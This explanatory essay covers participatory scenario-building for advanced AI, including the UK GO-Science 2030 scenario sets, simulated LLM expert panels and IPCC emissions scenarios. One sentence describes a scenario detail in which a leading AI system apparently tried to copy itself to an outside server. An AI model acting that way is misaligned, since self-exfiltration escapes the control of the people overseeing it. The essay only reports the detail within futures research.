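# Building shared scenarios of advanced AI with stakeholders

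## What is a participatory scenario exercise?

A participatory scenario exercise brings people with different knowledge and interests together to write several accounts of how the future could unfold. They criticise and revise the drafts until the whole group can work from the same set. Environmental researchers have run such exercises for decades, and since 2023 governments, institutes and coalitions have tried the method on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors. Participants are usually called stakeholders, meaning people or bodies that affect the outcome or are affected by it. People use "scenario" and "participatory" to mean very different things, so both terms need defining first.

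### Scenarios, forecasts, projections and plans

Complaints about the word "scenario" are nearly as old as the method. In 1968 an analyst writing for RAND, the American defence research institute, was already grumbling that specialists took the scenarios of their own field for the only real ones. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, checked the complaint against more than 400 full and partial definitions and found less disorder than the field had supposed. Writers mostly agree that a scenario concerns the future and the external forces at work there, that it is possible and plausible, that it takes the form of a story or narrative description, and that it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives which someone has prepared systematically. (Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on one school, intuitive logics, in which groups reason their way to plausible stories through discussion.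 Some of the agreement may come from that choice of texts.)

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that someone can later score. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* ranks such terms by the confidence their users claim: most for forecasts and predictions, less for projections, which often hang on stated assumptions, and less again for scenarios. Take one question, how much of AI research AI systems will do by 2030. With made-up figures, it can take four forms:

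- Forecast: "There is a 35% chance that in December 2030 AI systems will complete at least half of the research tasks at the three largest AI developers without human help." Given an agreed way of counting tasks, anyone can check this in January 2031.
- Projection: "If the share is 10% in 2026 and rises by ten percentage points a year, it will reach 50% in 2030." The arithmetic holds whatever happens. The condition may not.
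- Scenario: "By 2028 AI systems design and run most experiments, but computing power stays scarce, so researchers spend their days choosing among machine-written proposals. Two companies stop publishing. Governments learn of the change from departing staff." A companion scenario might have automation stall at routine programming.
- Plan: "From 2027 the ministry will require every developer to report the share twice a year, and will hire forty inspectors to check the reports."

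The scenario covers several topics (computing power, publication, what governments know) and leaves out most of the detail. According to the Climate Change Science Program, both features are typical, and exercises usually produce two to seven scenarios, with three or four most often recommended. Even when confidence in a scenario is low, somebody has to judge the situation likely enough to be worth a busy person's time.

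In a plan, people commit to actions within their control, whereas a scenario mostly describes events outside it. This distinction is harder to draw when AI developers take part, because a company's decision to automate its own laboratory is a plan for the company but an external event for the other participants.

### What could happen, and what people want to happen

An exploratory scenario describes something that could happen, whether or not anyone wants it to. A normative scenario starts from a future the group wants, and the group then works mostly by backcasting, which means reasoning backward from that future to the steps that would lead there. Suppose the group wants a 2030 in which AI systems do most AI research and outside inspectors can verify what those systems are doing. The inspectors then need legal access by 2029, which requires a statute by 2028, which requires an agreed method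 of measurement by 2027. If nobody can think of a way to get the measurement by 2027, the group learns that its goal may not be achievable by 2030.

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenario studies by whether the user asks what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Answers to "what will happen?" are forecasts in the sense above, and the paper concedes that early scenario writers would not have called them scenarios. Real exercises do not always fit one of these types. van Notten (2003) treats the inclusion of norms and the direction of reasoning as separate characteristics, and notes that hybrids are common. For example, a group can reason backward from a future it dreads to find out what would prevent it.

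One reason to state the values openly is that scenarios, like any decision aid, can be used to justify a choice someone has already made. The Climate Change Science Program explains that analysts who put their preferences into the target state hope to keep them out of later reasoning about how to reach it. In a mixed group, exploratory scenarios require participants to agree only on what is possible, while a single normative scenario requires them to agree on what is good.

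### From RAND and Shell to many authors

The method grew out of war games. In the 1940s and 1950s, analysts, chiefly at RAND, ran exercises in which players had to respond to an imagined international crisis. They called the outline of the crisis a "scenario", a word borrowed from film and theatre. The best known of these analysts was Herman Kahn, who joined RAND in 1947 and founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*.

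The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines scenarios as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. These sequences show the branching points where a decision matters, and they can substitute for case histories when few real ones exist. The text also addresses the objection that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. It argues that analysts do not use scenarios to predict, that critics can hardly be sure a scenario departs from a reality nobody yet knows, and that when a scenario is absurd, the fault lies with that scenario. This defense is fair up to a point, but it makes the method very hard to criticize, because each failure counts only against a single scenario.

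Pierre Wack brought the idea into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. According to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the company had introduced a planning system in 1965 that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that the oil market would shift from a buyers' to a sellers' market. At Shell's French subsidiary, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil regime, to produce four scenarios. (Morphological analysis combines many factors in the same way and removes the inconsistent combinations.) The scenarios were of little use because the strategies they suggested were obvious, simplistic and conflicting. A later set for the whole group was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top management still could not act on it.

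Wack's remedy was to separate what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain, and to study the interests of the main actors. For instance, Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. He concluded that scenarios help only if they change how decision makers believe the world works. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits Wack and Ian Wilson of General Electric with replacing Kahn's sequence of events with a set of alternative end states, which changed the meaning of "scenario". Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its scenarios but Wack's did not, and practitioners still disagree about whether to do so.

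Shell's reputation for foresight owes a good deal to Wack's own account. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archive, describes this mythologisation and interprets the scenarios as tools of influence too. Shell shared the first batch with policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. The article's claim that Shell used the scenarios to defend the standing of big oil companies is an interpretation, but their documented circulation makes it hard to dismiss.

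When one interested party writes scenarios for others, it also chooses which questions matter. Later exercises moved towards having several authors. In the early 1990s, South Africans from opposing camps wrote scenarios together at Mont Fleur. *Participatory scenario planning*, by Hamann, Hichert and Sitas, describes the participatory version as an extension of a corporate and military tool into research that engages stakeholders. Wack advised one company and could ask whether its managers had changed their minds, but a group of ministries, firms and campaigners has no common decision to make, and its members may disagree about what needs deciding.

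### Degrees of participation

The weakest form of participation is consultation, in which organisers collect opinions through surveys, interviews or meetings and then write the scenarios themselves. Asking for comments on a draft gives people something specific to object to, but the drafters decide which objections to accept. Co-writing lets participants shape the factors, the plots and the wording. In the strongest form, participants help decide which scenarios the group keeps. Because there is room for only three or four, whoever makes the final choice can exclude a possibility from all later analysis.

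The standard reference here is Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. INVENT, a European online inventory, lists the ladder's eight rungs in order: manipulation and therapy; informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein counted as tokenism; and partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The right to decide separates partnership from placation, where people may advise but the powerholders keep the decision. Arnstein was harsher still about consultation by itself. She calls it a sham unless other modes of participation accompany it, because nothing assures people that anyone will take their ideas into account, according to the extract reprinted in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*.

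On Arnstein's ladder, consultation and comments on a draft both count as tokenism, co-writing resembles partnership, and control over the final set of scenarios resembles delegated power. The comparison is loose because Arnstein wrote about programmes that spent money and cleared neighbourhoods. A scenario binds nobody, so control over its text gives participants much less power.

Organisers have ordinary reasons to call even the weakest forms of exercise "participatory", and the word doesn't imply any minimum level of involvement. Consultation is cheap, and a survey of several hundred people looks more inclusive than a workshop where twenty people write something. Consultation also lets organisers claim public involvement without giving up control of the text. In 1969, Arnstein was already complaining that people argued about participation in "misleading euphemisms".

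*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) calls its method "a participatory approach" in its subtitle, but as scenario work it is consultation, because the public did not help create the scenarios. The researchers chose ten harms, and GPT-4 wrote short scenarios about generative AI in the media. Members of the public read these and proposed who should do what to prevent the harm. The researchers merged the answers and dropped those unsuited to policy, and a second group rated the remaining 228 proposals. A language model then turned the ratings into fact sheets for policymakers. The paper describes all this openly, and the design suits its purpose of gathering lay views on remedies.

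### Three reasons and three guest lists

In *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, a review of European projects, Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021) observe that few studies ask exactly why, how and to what ends organisers include stakeholders. Organisers should settle why early, because whom they invite depends on the reason. They usually give some mixture of three reasons: stakeholders have useful knowledge, they have a right to a say, and they are more likely to use a result they helped to produce.

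In the exercise on automated AI research, whom to invite depends on why the organiser wants participants. An organiser who wants knowledge invites engineers from frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems), people who test those systems, and specialists in chips and electricity. Two experts who disagree are more useful than five who share a view, and nobody needs to represent anyone. If the reason is that people have a right to a say, the organiser has to start with those who bear the consequences: junior researchers whose posts may disappear, workers in other trades, and people in countries with no developer at all. Most of them know little about how AI research works, but that is no reason to leave them out. The hard problem is then deciding who may speak for the millions of people who are absent. An organiser who cares most about the results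 being used invites officials who draft rules, managers who control budgets, and legislators' staff, and should choose people with authority even when they have less time to take part than people without it.

Some people belong on all three lists, but too few to fill a room. With twenty-five seats, inviting an engineer means leaving out a trade unionist or an official. Organisers who cite all three reasons and then invite whoever they already know probably serve none of those purposes well.

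### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Researchers on environmental assessment often judge whether an exercise has worked by three tests from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). Information is salient if it is relevant to the decisions an actor faces, which includes arriving in time and at the right scale. It is credible if the actor perceives it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. The process is legitimate if the actor perceives it as unbiased and fair, with due regard for the values and concerns of different parties. Knowledgeable participants mainly help with credibility, affected participants with legitimacy, and likely users with salience, although one person can help with more than one.

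Cash and colleagues argue that each quality has a threshold, and that strength in two cannot make up for a serious lack of the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment covered questions that held little interest for its main intended audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put credibility first, and in the panel's early years participants from developing countries began to question the shortage of scientists and perspectives from their countries.

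Efforts to raise one quality can lower another. Involving decision makers makes experts more likely to answer the right questions, but it can also make the science look politically tainted. Excluding them protects credibility but reduces salience. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for balancing these qualities, but they describe a case that balanced them. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers posed the questions for a model of the aquifer, federal and university scientists built it under peer review, and a local water manager and an agricultural adviser mediated between them.

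The evidence for the framework comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and comparative case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. It gives reasonably good support to the claim that the three qualities matter, but little support for strict thresholds. The later journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), says only that efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they raise all three together. The cases are also not scenario exercises, which matters for credibility. Users of an El Niño forecast can eventually check whether it was right, but users of a scenario set can't, because each scenario is only one of several possibilities.

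They have to judge by proxy instead, as Cash and colleagues say people often do anyway, by looking at who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether interests steered the result. Audiences interpret these signs differently. Involving a senior researcher from an AI company could make a set of scenarios more credible to engineers but less credible to anyone who suspects the company of steering the work.

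## How do people build a set of scenarios together?

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, has built scenarios of advanced AI twice and published its method both times. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the set it made in 2023, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) revises that set. The usual process is to choose a question and participants, list the forces that drive change, rank them, turn the main uncertainties into axes, select combinations of outcomes, write the stories, attach numbers where possible, and send the result out for review. Every step involves decisions, and often the organiser makes them rather than the group.

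### Choosing the question and the people

The organiser usually chooses the question before the other participants join. GO-Science asked how frontier AI could develop by 2030 and what that would mean for the UK. It also excluded new UK government policy from every scenario, so that officials could test any policy against all of them. A scenario in which Parliament had already passed a licensing law would not help them decide whether to pass one. Because most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would need policy, GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future, and every scenario in the 2023 set is unpleasant. It acknowledged that a UK government that does nothing until 2030 is implausible.

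More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and rounds of review. They worked fast because the results had to feed into the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and GO-Science warned that it might have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. The full report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science published it only in April 2025. By then its evidence was more than a year old, and GO-Science had expected parts of the scenarios to become outdated quickly.

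For the revision, 13 government departments and bodies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed drafts or gave advice. GO-Science lists them all. The outside experts include Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Francesca Rossi of IBM, academics and think tank researchers. The list has no trade union or consumer group, although one of the six axes concerns people losing their jobs. This selection is reasonable if the organiser wants expertise and wants officials to use the scenarios, but poor if the organiser thinks affected people have a right to a say.

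### From driving forces to axes

Participants next list everything that could affect how the future turns out. They then rank each item by importance and by how hard it is to predict, often by placing notes on a chart. Important items that look predictable go into the background of every scenario, and important items that are hard to predict become the critical uncertainties.

A group can be wrong about what is predictable. In 2023, GO-Science treated it as a background assumption that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier and quickly catch up with any advance made elsewhere. Three years later, it listed the failure of that assumption among the shocks officials should test their plans against.

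Desk research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which GO-Science clustered into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Clustering keeps the list short, but it assumes that the things in a cluster move together. In 2023, the access axis ran from "controlled", with large technology companies in charge and chips and data scarce, to "open", with many small developers and plentiful inputs. This left no place for a world where chips are scarce but open models flourish because they need fewer of them. Peer reviewers' comments led GO-Science to move constraints from the access axis to capability, which made it possible to describe that world in the 2026 scenario "Open Frontier".

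Each axis needs two ends that are extreme but still plausible for 2030. GO-Science called this an unrealistically binary simplification but accepted it to limit the number of scenarios. The risk is that the ends are too close together. In "AI Disappoints", the least dramatic scenario of the 2023 set, systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight. By 2026 GO-Science was writing that AI systems already operate with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains, which put them past the lower end of the range four years before 2030.

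### Thirty-two combinations, then thirteen, then five

Five axes with two possible outcomes each give 32 scenarios. GO-Science reduced them by morphological analysis, in which the group checks whether each outcome is compatible with every outcome on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so the group answers 40 questions of the form "could both of these be true in 2030?" Each "no" rules out the eight scenarios that contain that combination.

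Exclusions therefore add up fast. If the five axes stood in a row and no two neighbours could both be at their upper end, those four exclusions alone would leave 13 combinations, the same number GO-Science was left with. (Its method chapter does not list the pairs it ruled out.) Wrongly ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all the possible futures, and the people writing the stories will not come across them.

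Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios to help identify five that were diverse and interesting. Voting is a risky way to choose a diverse set because people vote for scenarios one at a time, and five popular scenarios may all share the same assumption.

The published scores suggest this is a real worry. Both sets rate each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis, where 5 means the most capability, openness, safety, adoption, cooperation or job loss. The most open scenarios in each set come first.

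| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 set** | | | | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | – | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | – | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | – | 1 |
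| **2026 set** | | | | | | |
| Open Frontier | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In 2023 every scenario with open access scored 1 or 2 on safety, and every scenario with controlled access scored 4 or 5. An official who tested a rule on open models against that set would have found every open future dangerous. The experts may have judged that openness and safety cannot coexist, or the vote may have dropped the cases where they do. The later set includes "Take-Off", in which controlled access is dangerous too, but neither set contains a future that is both open and safe.

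### Why six axes need more judgement than five

The revision has six axes because GO-Science made labour displacement a separate axis, after reviewers objected that the 2023 set mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. GO-Science also renamed several other axes. For example, "safety" became "security" and "geopolitics" became "global cooperation". Each axis is now a five-point scale, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, compared with 64 for six two-ended axes.

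Pairwise testing still works at that size. Six axes form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of scores, so a group willing to answer 375 questions could have a computer remove every full combination that conflicts with the answers. If that removed 99% of the full combinations, about 156 would remain, and there are some 720 million ways to choose five of them. Many of the 156 would also produce nearly the same story, since moving one score from 3 to 4 rarely changes a plot. Consistency rules can show that a future is possible, but people have to judge which five futures are worth an afternoon of a department's time.

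GO-Science seems to have started from its existing scenarios. Although it says it used the same methodology as before, an annex traces four of the five new scenarios to counterparts in the 2023 set, with new evidence and altered scores. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became "Transformation Economy", and its score for use rose from 3 to 5 on the grounds that mass job losses require most firms to have adopted the technology. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" merged into "Take-Off". This approach is sensible because it saves work and makes the new set easier to follow for officials who know the old one. It also means that choices made in 2023, including the vote, still shape the 2026 set.

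GO-Science added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, but law, social expectations and scarce computing power keep humans involved in most work. Many new jobs appear, and dangerous incidents have led allies to agree safety standards. It is the only scenario in either set with a cooperation score above 3. It also comes close to breaking the rule against UK policy, because the allies that set these standards include the Five Eyes intelligence partners, one of which is the UK. An official who wants to test a proposal for such standards would find them already in force in the scenario.

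The scenario "Slow Burn", for example, scores 1 for capability, 3 for access, 4 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for labour displacement and 3 for cooperation. A 1 marks the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, which can still be well above the present. AI systems in "Slow Burn" write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, although people are still better at open-ended work and at setting goals. Some scores vary within the source. Access is 3 in the scenario's own heading but 2 in the annex that compares the two sets, and security is about 5 in the written description of the chart. The scores are too imprecise for arithmetic but good enough for comparing scenarios.

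### The two-axis matrix

Many groups avoid this counting by keeping only two uncertainties. Taking two extremes of each gives four combinations, which fit in a two-by-two grid on a single sheet. Wack's four scenarios for Shell's French subsidiary had this form. Participants can see at a glance how the scenarios are derived, and they don't have to eliminate combinations or vote on them.

The hard decision becomes which two axes to use. Five uncertainties give ten possible pairs and six give 15, and the pair a group picks determines what the scenarios can be about. If GO-Science had crossed capability with global cooperation in 2023, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" would all have fallen into the cell for high capability and low cooperation, even though the first concerns dangerous open models, the second jobs, and the third a single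 system too general for anyone to evaluate. The matrix suits a group that already agrees on which two uncertainties matter most. Ministries, companies and campaigners seldom agree on this, and whoever chooses the axes for them settles much of the argument in advance.

### Storylines and numbers

A combination of scores gives only the outline of a scenario, and a small team usually writes the story. The writers have to explain how the world got from the present to the end state, so the 2023 stories each came with a list of turning points in 2025. The writers also add many details that the group never tested. In "Take-Off", for example, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true as told.

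In environmental research, Joseph Alcamo's "story and simulation" method uses computer models to check storylines during drafting. A panel of stakeholders and experts writes the storylines, and a technical team translates them into model inputs, such as population or energy use. The modellers bring the results back to the panel, which changes the story where the results contradict it, or asks for different inputs where the model doesn't capture what the panel meant. They repeat this until the storylines and results agree well enough, and then send both out for wider review.

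The weak point is translating a storyline into figures for a model. Ross and Ross (2026) note in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that this step still depends heavily on how modellers interpret the storyline, and that the resulting figures may be only loosely tied to it. If a panel writes "strong public support", its members have no say in the figure used for that phrase unless somebody asks them. Models also cover only some of the story. Energy modellers have decades of practice in estimating how a policy affects emissions, but nobody has a comparable model for estimating how secrecy between AI companies affects the rate of accidents.

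GO-Science has mostly used words rather than numbers. Its economic assumptions for 2026 compare the pace of AI adoption to that of electrification in "Slow Burn", the internet in "Open Frontier" and smartphones in "Augmented Growth". GO-Science says that modelling is under way elsewhere in government. Even rough modelling would have helped. The overview of "Open Frontier" describes a "modest economic uplift", but the table of assumptions lists a "considerable growth uplift" for the same scenario, and a modeller would have had to ask which was meant. "Augmented Growth" describes an economic boom and says the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s. That is about 2.9% a year, which is probably less than most readers would expect from a "boom".

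### Review, and what the public was asked

Reviewers changed the structure of the 2026 set, which gained a new axis for jobs. Expert review works well for structural faults like this. For the 2023 set, GO-Science also wanted the public's views, so it and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the research company Thinks to gather them.

Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions of AI. Each attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online. At the first, they discussed what they knew about AI and ranked four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints. They then looked at summaries of the five scenarios, considered the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each, and revisited their rankings. At the second, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first workshop and discussed who should do what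 about the main risks and opportunities.

Participants wanted AI to be capable enough to be useful, but agreed that this should never come at the expense of safety. They held government and regulators responsible for making sure AI is developed safely and for protecting jobs. The risks they named included mass unemployment, unfairly shared gains, more sophisticated crime, and the loss of skills and social contact. They found it harder to picture opportunities, although medical uses impressed some of them.

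GO-Science acknowledges that scenarios written to highlight problems probably made risks easier to name, though participants voiced more concern than excitement even before they saw the scenarios. The wording also affected the ranking, because the facilitators defined a safer system as more reliable, better understood and appropriately used, and few people would vote against that. With 32 participants in a hurried project, the results give some evidence of how people reason when they consider these futures, but very little evidence of how many Britons hold each view. GO-Science called for a much larger public dialogue.

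The workshops supplied two of the key findings in the 2023 report but do not appear to have altered the scenarios. Thinks presented the five futures as finished summaries, the stated aim was to learn how people perceived them, and GO-Science credits only experts in its account of how it built the set. In Arnstein's terms, this was consultation. Participants said they wanted developers to put safety first and capability to grow slowly, so they might well have asked for a future like that if they had been able to add one.

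Users make the last round of changes. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set by assuming high AI capability and keeping only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It reasoned that its real question is how the health system deploys advanced AI. This left out the two scenarios in which progress slows, although a hospital can also suffer if it reorganises around a technology that then stalls. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether its versions were credible and complete, and refined them.

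### Letting a language model write the draft

In most workshops, participants supply ideas and receive finished stories weeks later, without seeing how the stories were made from their ideas. Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, tried to change this in a one-day workshop on the future of recycling in the Swedish city of Borås. Ten managers from the municipal energy and environment company worked in two groups with a table of seven themes, each with two or three possible directions, for a total of 288 combinations. Each group picked one direction per theme and gave its combination a title. Nobody tested whether the chosen directions were consistent with each other.

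The facilitators then typed the choices into ChatGPT and refined the output with further prompts. The managers were listening to a presentation at the time and took no part in the prompting. Afterwards they discussed the drafts and what each would mean for the company, and the drafts changed again.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were about 3.8 for feeling ownership of a scenario because they had created it, 4.3 for the value ChatGPT had added, and 3.5 for the clarity of the method. Only half thought their own scenario captured the future best, which is mildly reassuring because organisers don't want people to become too attached to their own story. Persson and colleagues call the study a pilot, and it had no comparison group, so the managers might have felt just as much ownership if a person had written the drafts.

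The drafts are more informative than the survey. In one of the two sample scenarios the researchers prepared with ChatGPT beforehand, private companies take over waste management and create incentives for products that are easier to recycle. In a scenario built from the managers' choices, private companies also take over, but the result is "a lack of coordination and efficiency". No manager had chosen either consequence. Persson and colleagues report that ChatGPT treated some trends as positive that participants considered negative, and that the mismatch started a useful discussion. That discussion was useful because ten people who knew the business were there to object. Persson and colleagues also concede that the model replaces one black box, the expert writer, with another.

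### Replacing the panel

Ross and Ross go much further and have a language model play every participant. Their paper, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, applies the idea to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview first plays five experts who agree on 15 factors, each with three possible states, which gives more than 14 million combinations. The same model then plays ten stakeholders, including industry, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, who choose a pathway. Finally, it plays three specialists who turn the pathway into numbers.

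They test consistency with cross-impact balance analysis, which weighs how factors influence each other instead of only ruling out incompatible pairs, as morphological analysis does. The panel scores how strongly each state of a factor helps or hinders each state of every other factor, from −3 to +3. To check a scenario, one takes each factor in turn and, for each of its possible states, adds up the scores given by the other factors' states in that scenario. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, or tied for it. Suppose high public acceptance gives a strong electricity grid +2 and a weak one −2, while slow permitting gives a strong grid −3 and a weak one +2. The strong grid totals −1 and the weak grid 0, so a scenario that combines high acceptance, slow permitting and a strong grid is inconsistent.

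Fifteen factors with three states each require 1,890 such scores. Producing that many would exhaust most human panels, but a model can do it in batches. Ross and Ross also have the model rate its confidence in each score. They then vary the scores at random across 10,000 runs, more widely where confidence is low, to see which pathways keep appearing. They warn that a scenario can pass the test and still make a poor story. In the pathway that their simulated stakeholders chose, climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random draw, and whoever writes the storyline has to explain the change afterwards.

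A simulated panel would have to pass the three tests of salience, credibility and legitimacy, and salience looks achievable. Ross and Ross expect a new set of scenarios to take days, compared with months for a conventional process, at almost no extra cost per run. An organiser can also fit the question to a pending decision. GO-Science's 2023 set shows how damaging delay can be. But speed helps only if the organiser asks what users need to know, and a simulated official will not complain if the question is wrong.

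Credibility is harder to establish. The model's deliberations run to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can trace a score back to the argument given for it, which few human workshops allow. But the five experts are all played by one model, so they share the same training and blind spots. They disagree because they were instructed to, so their consensus is little better evidence than a single opinion. Ross and Ross did not compare their panel with a human one. Giving real energy experts the same 15 factors and comparing the scores would be a fairly cheap way to do so. Until then, the output is best treated as a first draft for real experts to criticize, and the method lets them step in at any stage.

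A simulated panel can't make a set of scenarios legitimate, at least when people have opposed interests in the question. A simulated trade unionist represents no members and can't walk out. The organisers also told the panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, which a real industry delegate might have contested before agreeing to take part. Scenarios of advanced AI would add a conflict of interest. The most capable language models come from frontier developers, so a company whose conduct is in question would supply the model that simulates every participant, including the company's critics.

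## What have the shared scenarios of global environmental assessments produced?

GO-Science wrote its scenarios for one government, whereas environmental researchers have written sets for anyone to use, and three of these became a common starting point for work in many countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published the first in 2000. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment followed in 2005 with four scenarios about nature and human well-being. Most climate researchers now use the third set, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Experts wrote all three, and outsiders had much less influence than the word "shared" suggests.

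### Four stories and forty scenarios

Climate modellers can't project warming without assumptions about future greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC issued emissions scenarios in 1990 and 1992, and in 1996 its plenary asked for a new set. The IPCC published the new set in *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which researchers call SRES after its full title, *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. More than 50 people from 18 countries wrote it, including members of six modelling groups. They began by collecting more than 400 published scenarios, of which 190 extended to 2100, according to the IPCC's *SRES Writing Team, Approach, and Process*.

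The whole team then wrote four storylines, arranged along two axes, one global or regional and the other economic or environmental. Each storyline led to a "family" of scenarios. The figures below come from the scenario the IPCC chose to illustrate each family. In 1990 the world had 5.3 billion people and an output of $21 trillion, and income per head in the industrialised countries was 16.1 times that in the developing countries.

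| Family | Storyline | Population in 2100 (billions) | World output in 2100 (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Rich-to-poor income ratio in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Global, economic: fast growth, incomes converge | 7.1 | 529 | 1.6 |
| A2 | Regional, economic: self-reliance, slow technical change | 15.1 | 243 | 4.2 |
| B1 | Global, environmental: services and clean technology | 7.0 | 328 | 1.8 |
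| B2 | Regional, environmental: local solutions | 10.4 | 235 | 3.0 |

Six modelling teams used the storylines to produce 40 quantitative scenarios. They adopted common assumptions about population and economic output in 26 of these and interpreted the storylines in their own way in the other 14. Using several models showed how much of a result came from the model and its assumptions rather than from the storyline. For example, in the version of A1 with a balanced mix of energy sources, the world's primary energy use in 2100 ranged from 1,002 to 2,683 exajoules, a range that readers could not have seen from one team's figure.

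Two illustrative scenarios in the A1 family have almost the same population, output and energy use in 2100, but one relies on fossil fuels and the other mostly doesn't. Coal supplies 29% of primary energy in the first and 1% in the second. A policymaker can therefore infer little about emissions from wealth alone. Across the whole set of scenarios, cumulative carbon emissions to 2100 range from about 770 to 2,540 billion tonnes.

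No scenario includes new climate policy, because the terms of reference ruled it out. GO-Science later excluded new UK policy for a similar reason. The IPCC assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. It said that none was a best guess and that most analyses should use more than one scenario family. But it still judged which scenarios deserved attention, because it left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios that lay far from the rest of the literature.

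### Who could comment, and when

The IPCC advertised in scientific journals for participants, and in June 1998 it put four draft scenarios on a website. The "open process" lasted until January 1999. An appendix to the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* lists three kinds of submission: published scenarios that the team had missed, new scenarios developed from the drafts, and general suggestions, preferably with references. Most were of the first two kinds, so most contributors needed a published scenario or the means to produce one. The team used the submissions to revise the drafts and to add alternatives within each scenario family. The website recorded more than 34,000 accesses from some 3,000 computers, but these figures do not measure how many people influenced the scenarios.

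Formal review followed. In the IPCC's usual procedure, experts comment on one draft, experts and governments comment together on the next, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers. The SRES review involved 89 experts. At the final meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000, delegates agreed changes to the summary that required the writers to change the underlying report too. Governments thus had something close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder, while everyone else could only comment, which ranks much lower.

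Climate modellers received the draft scenarios in June 1998, well before the formal review ended, because the IPCC wanted their results in time for its next assessment. This was a sensible way to meet the deadline, but it meant that a reviewer who objected to a scenario's structure could be objecting to something modellers were already using.

### The quarrel over exchange rates

The best-known criticism of SRES came after publication, from Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's national statistics office, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD. In *The IPCC Emission Scenarios*, Castles and Henderson (2003) called the 40 scenarios "technically unsound" because the modellers had compared countries' incomes at market exchange rates.

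Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a dollar changed into a poor country's currency usually buys more there than it does in the United States. Statisticians therefore prefer to compare living standards using purchasing power parity, a conversion that corrects for price differences. Several SRES storylines assume that poor countries will close most of the income gap with rich ones, so a wider starting gap requires faster growth. Castles and Henderson concluded that the projected incomes of developing regions were improbably high, even in the scenarios with the lowest emissions, and that the set therefore did not cover the full range of uncertainty.

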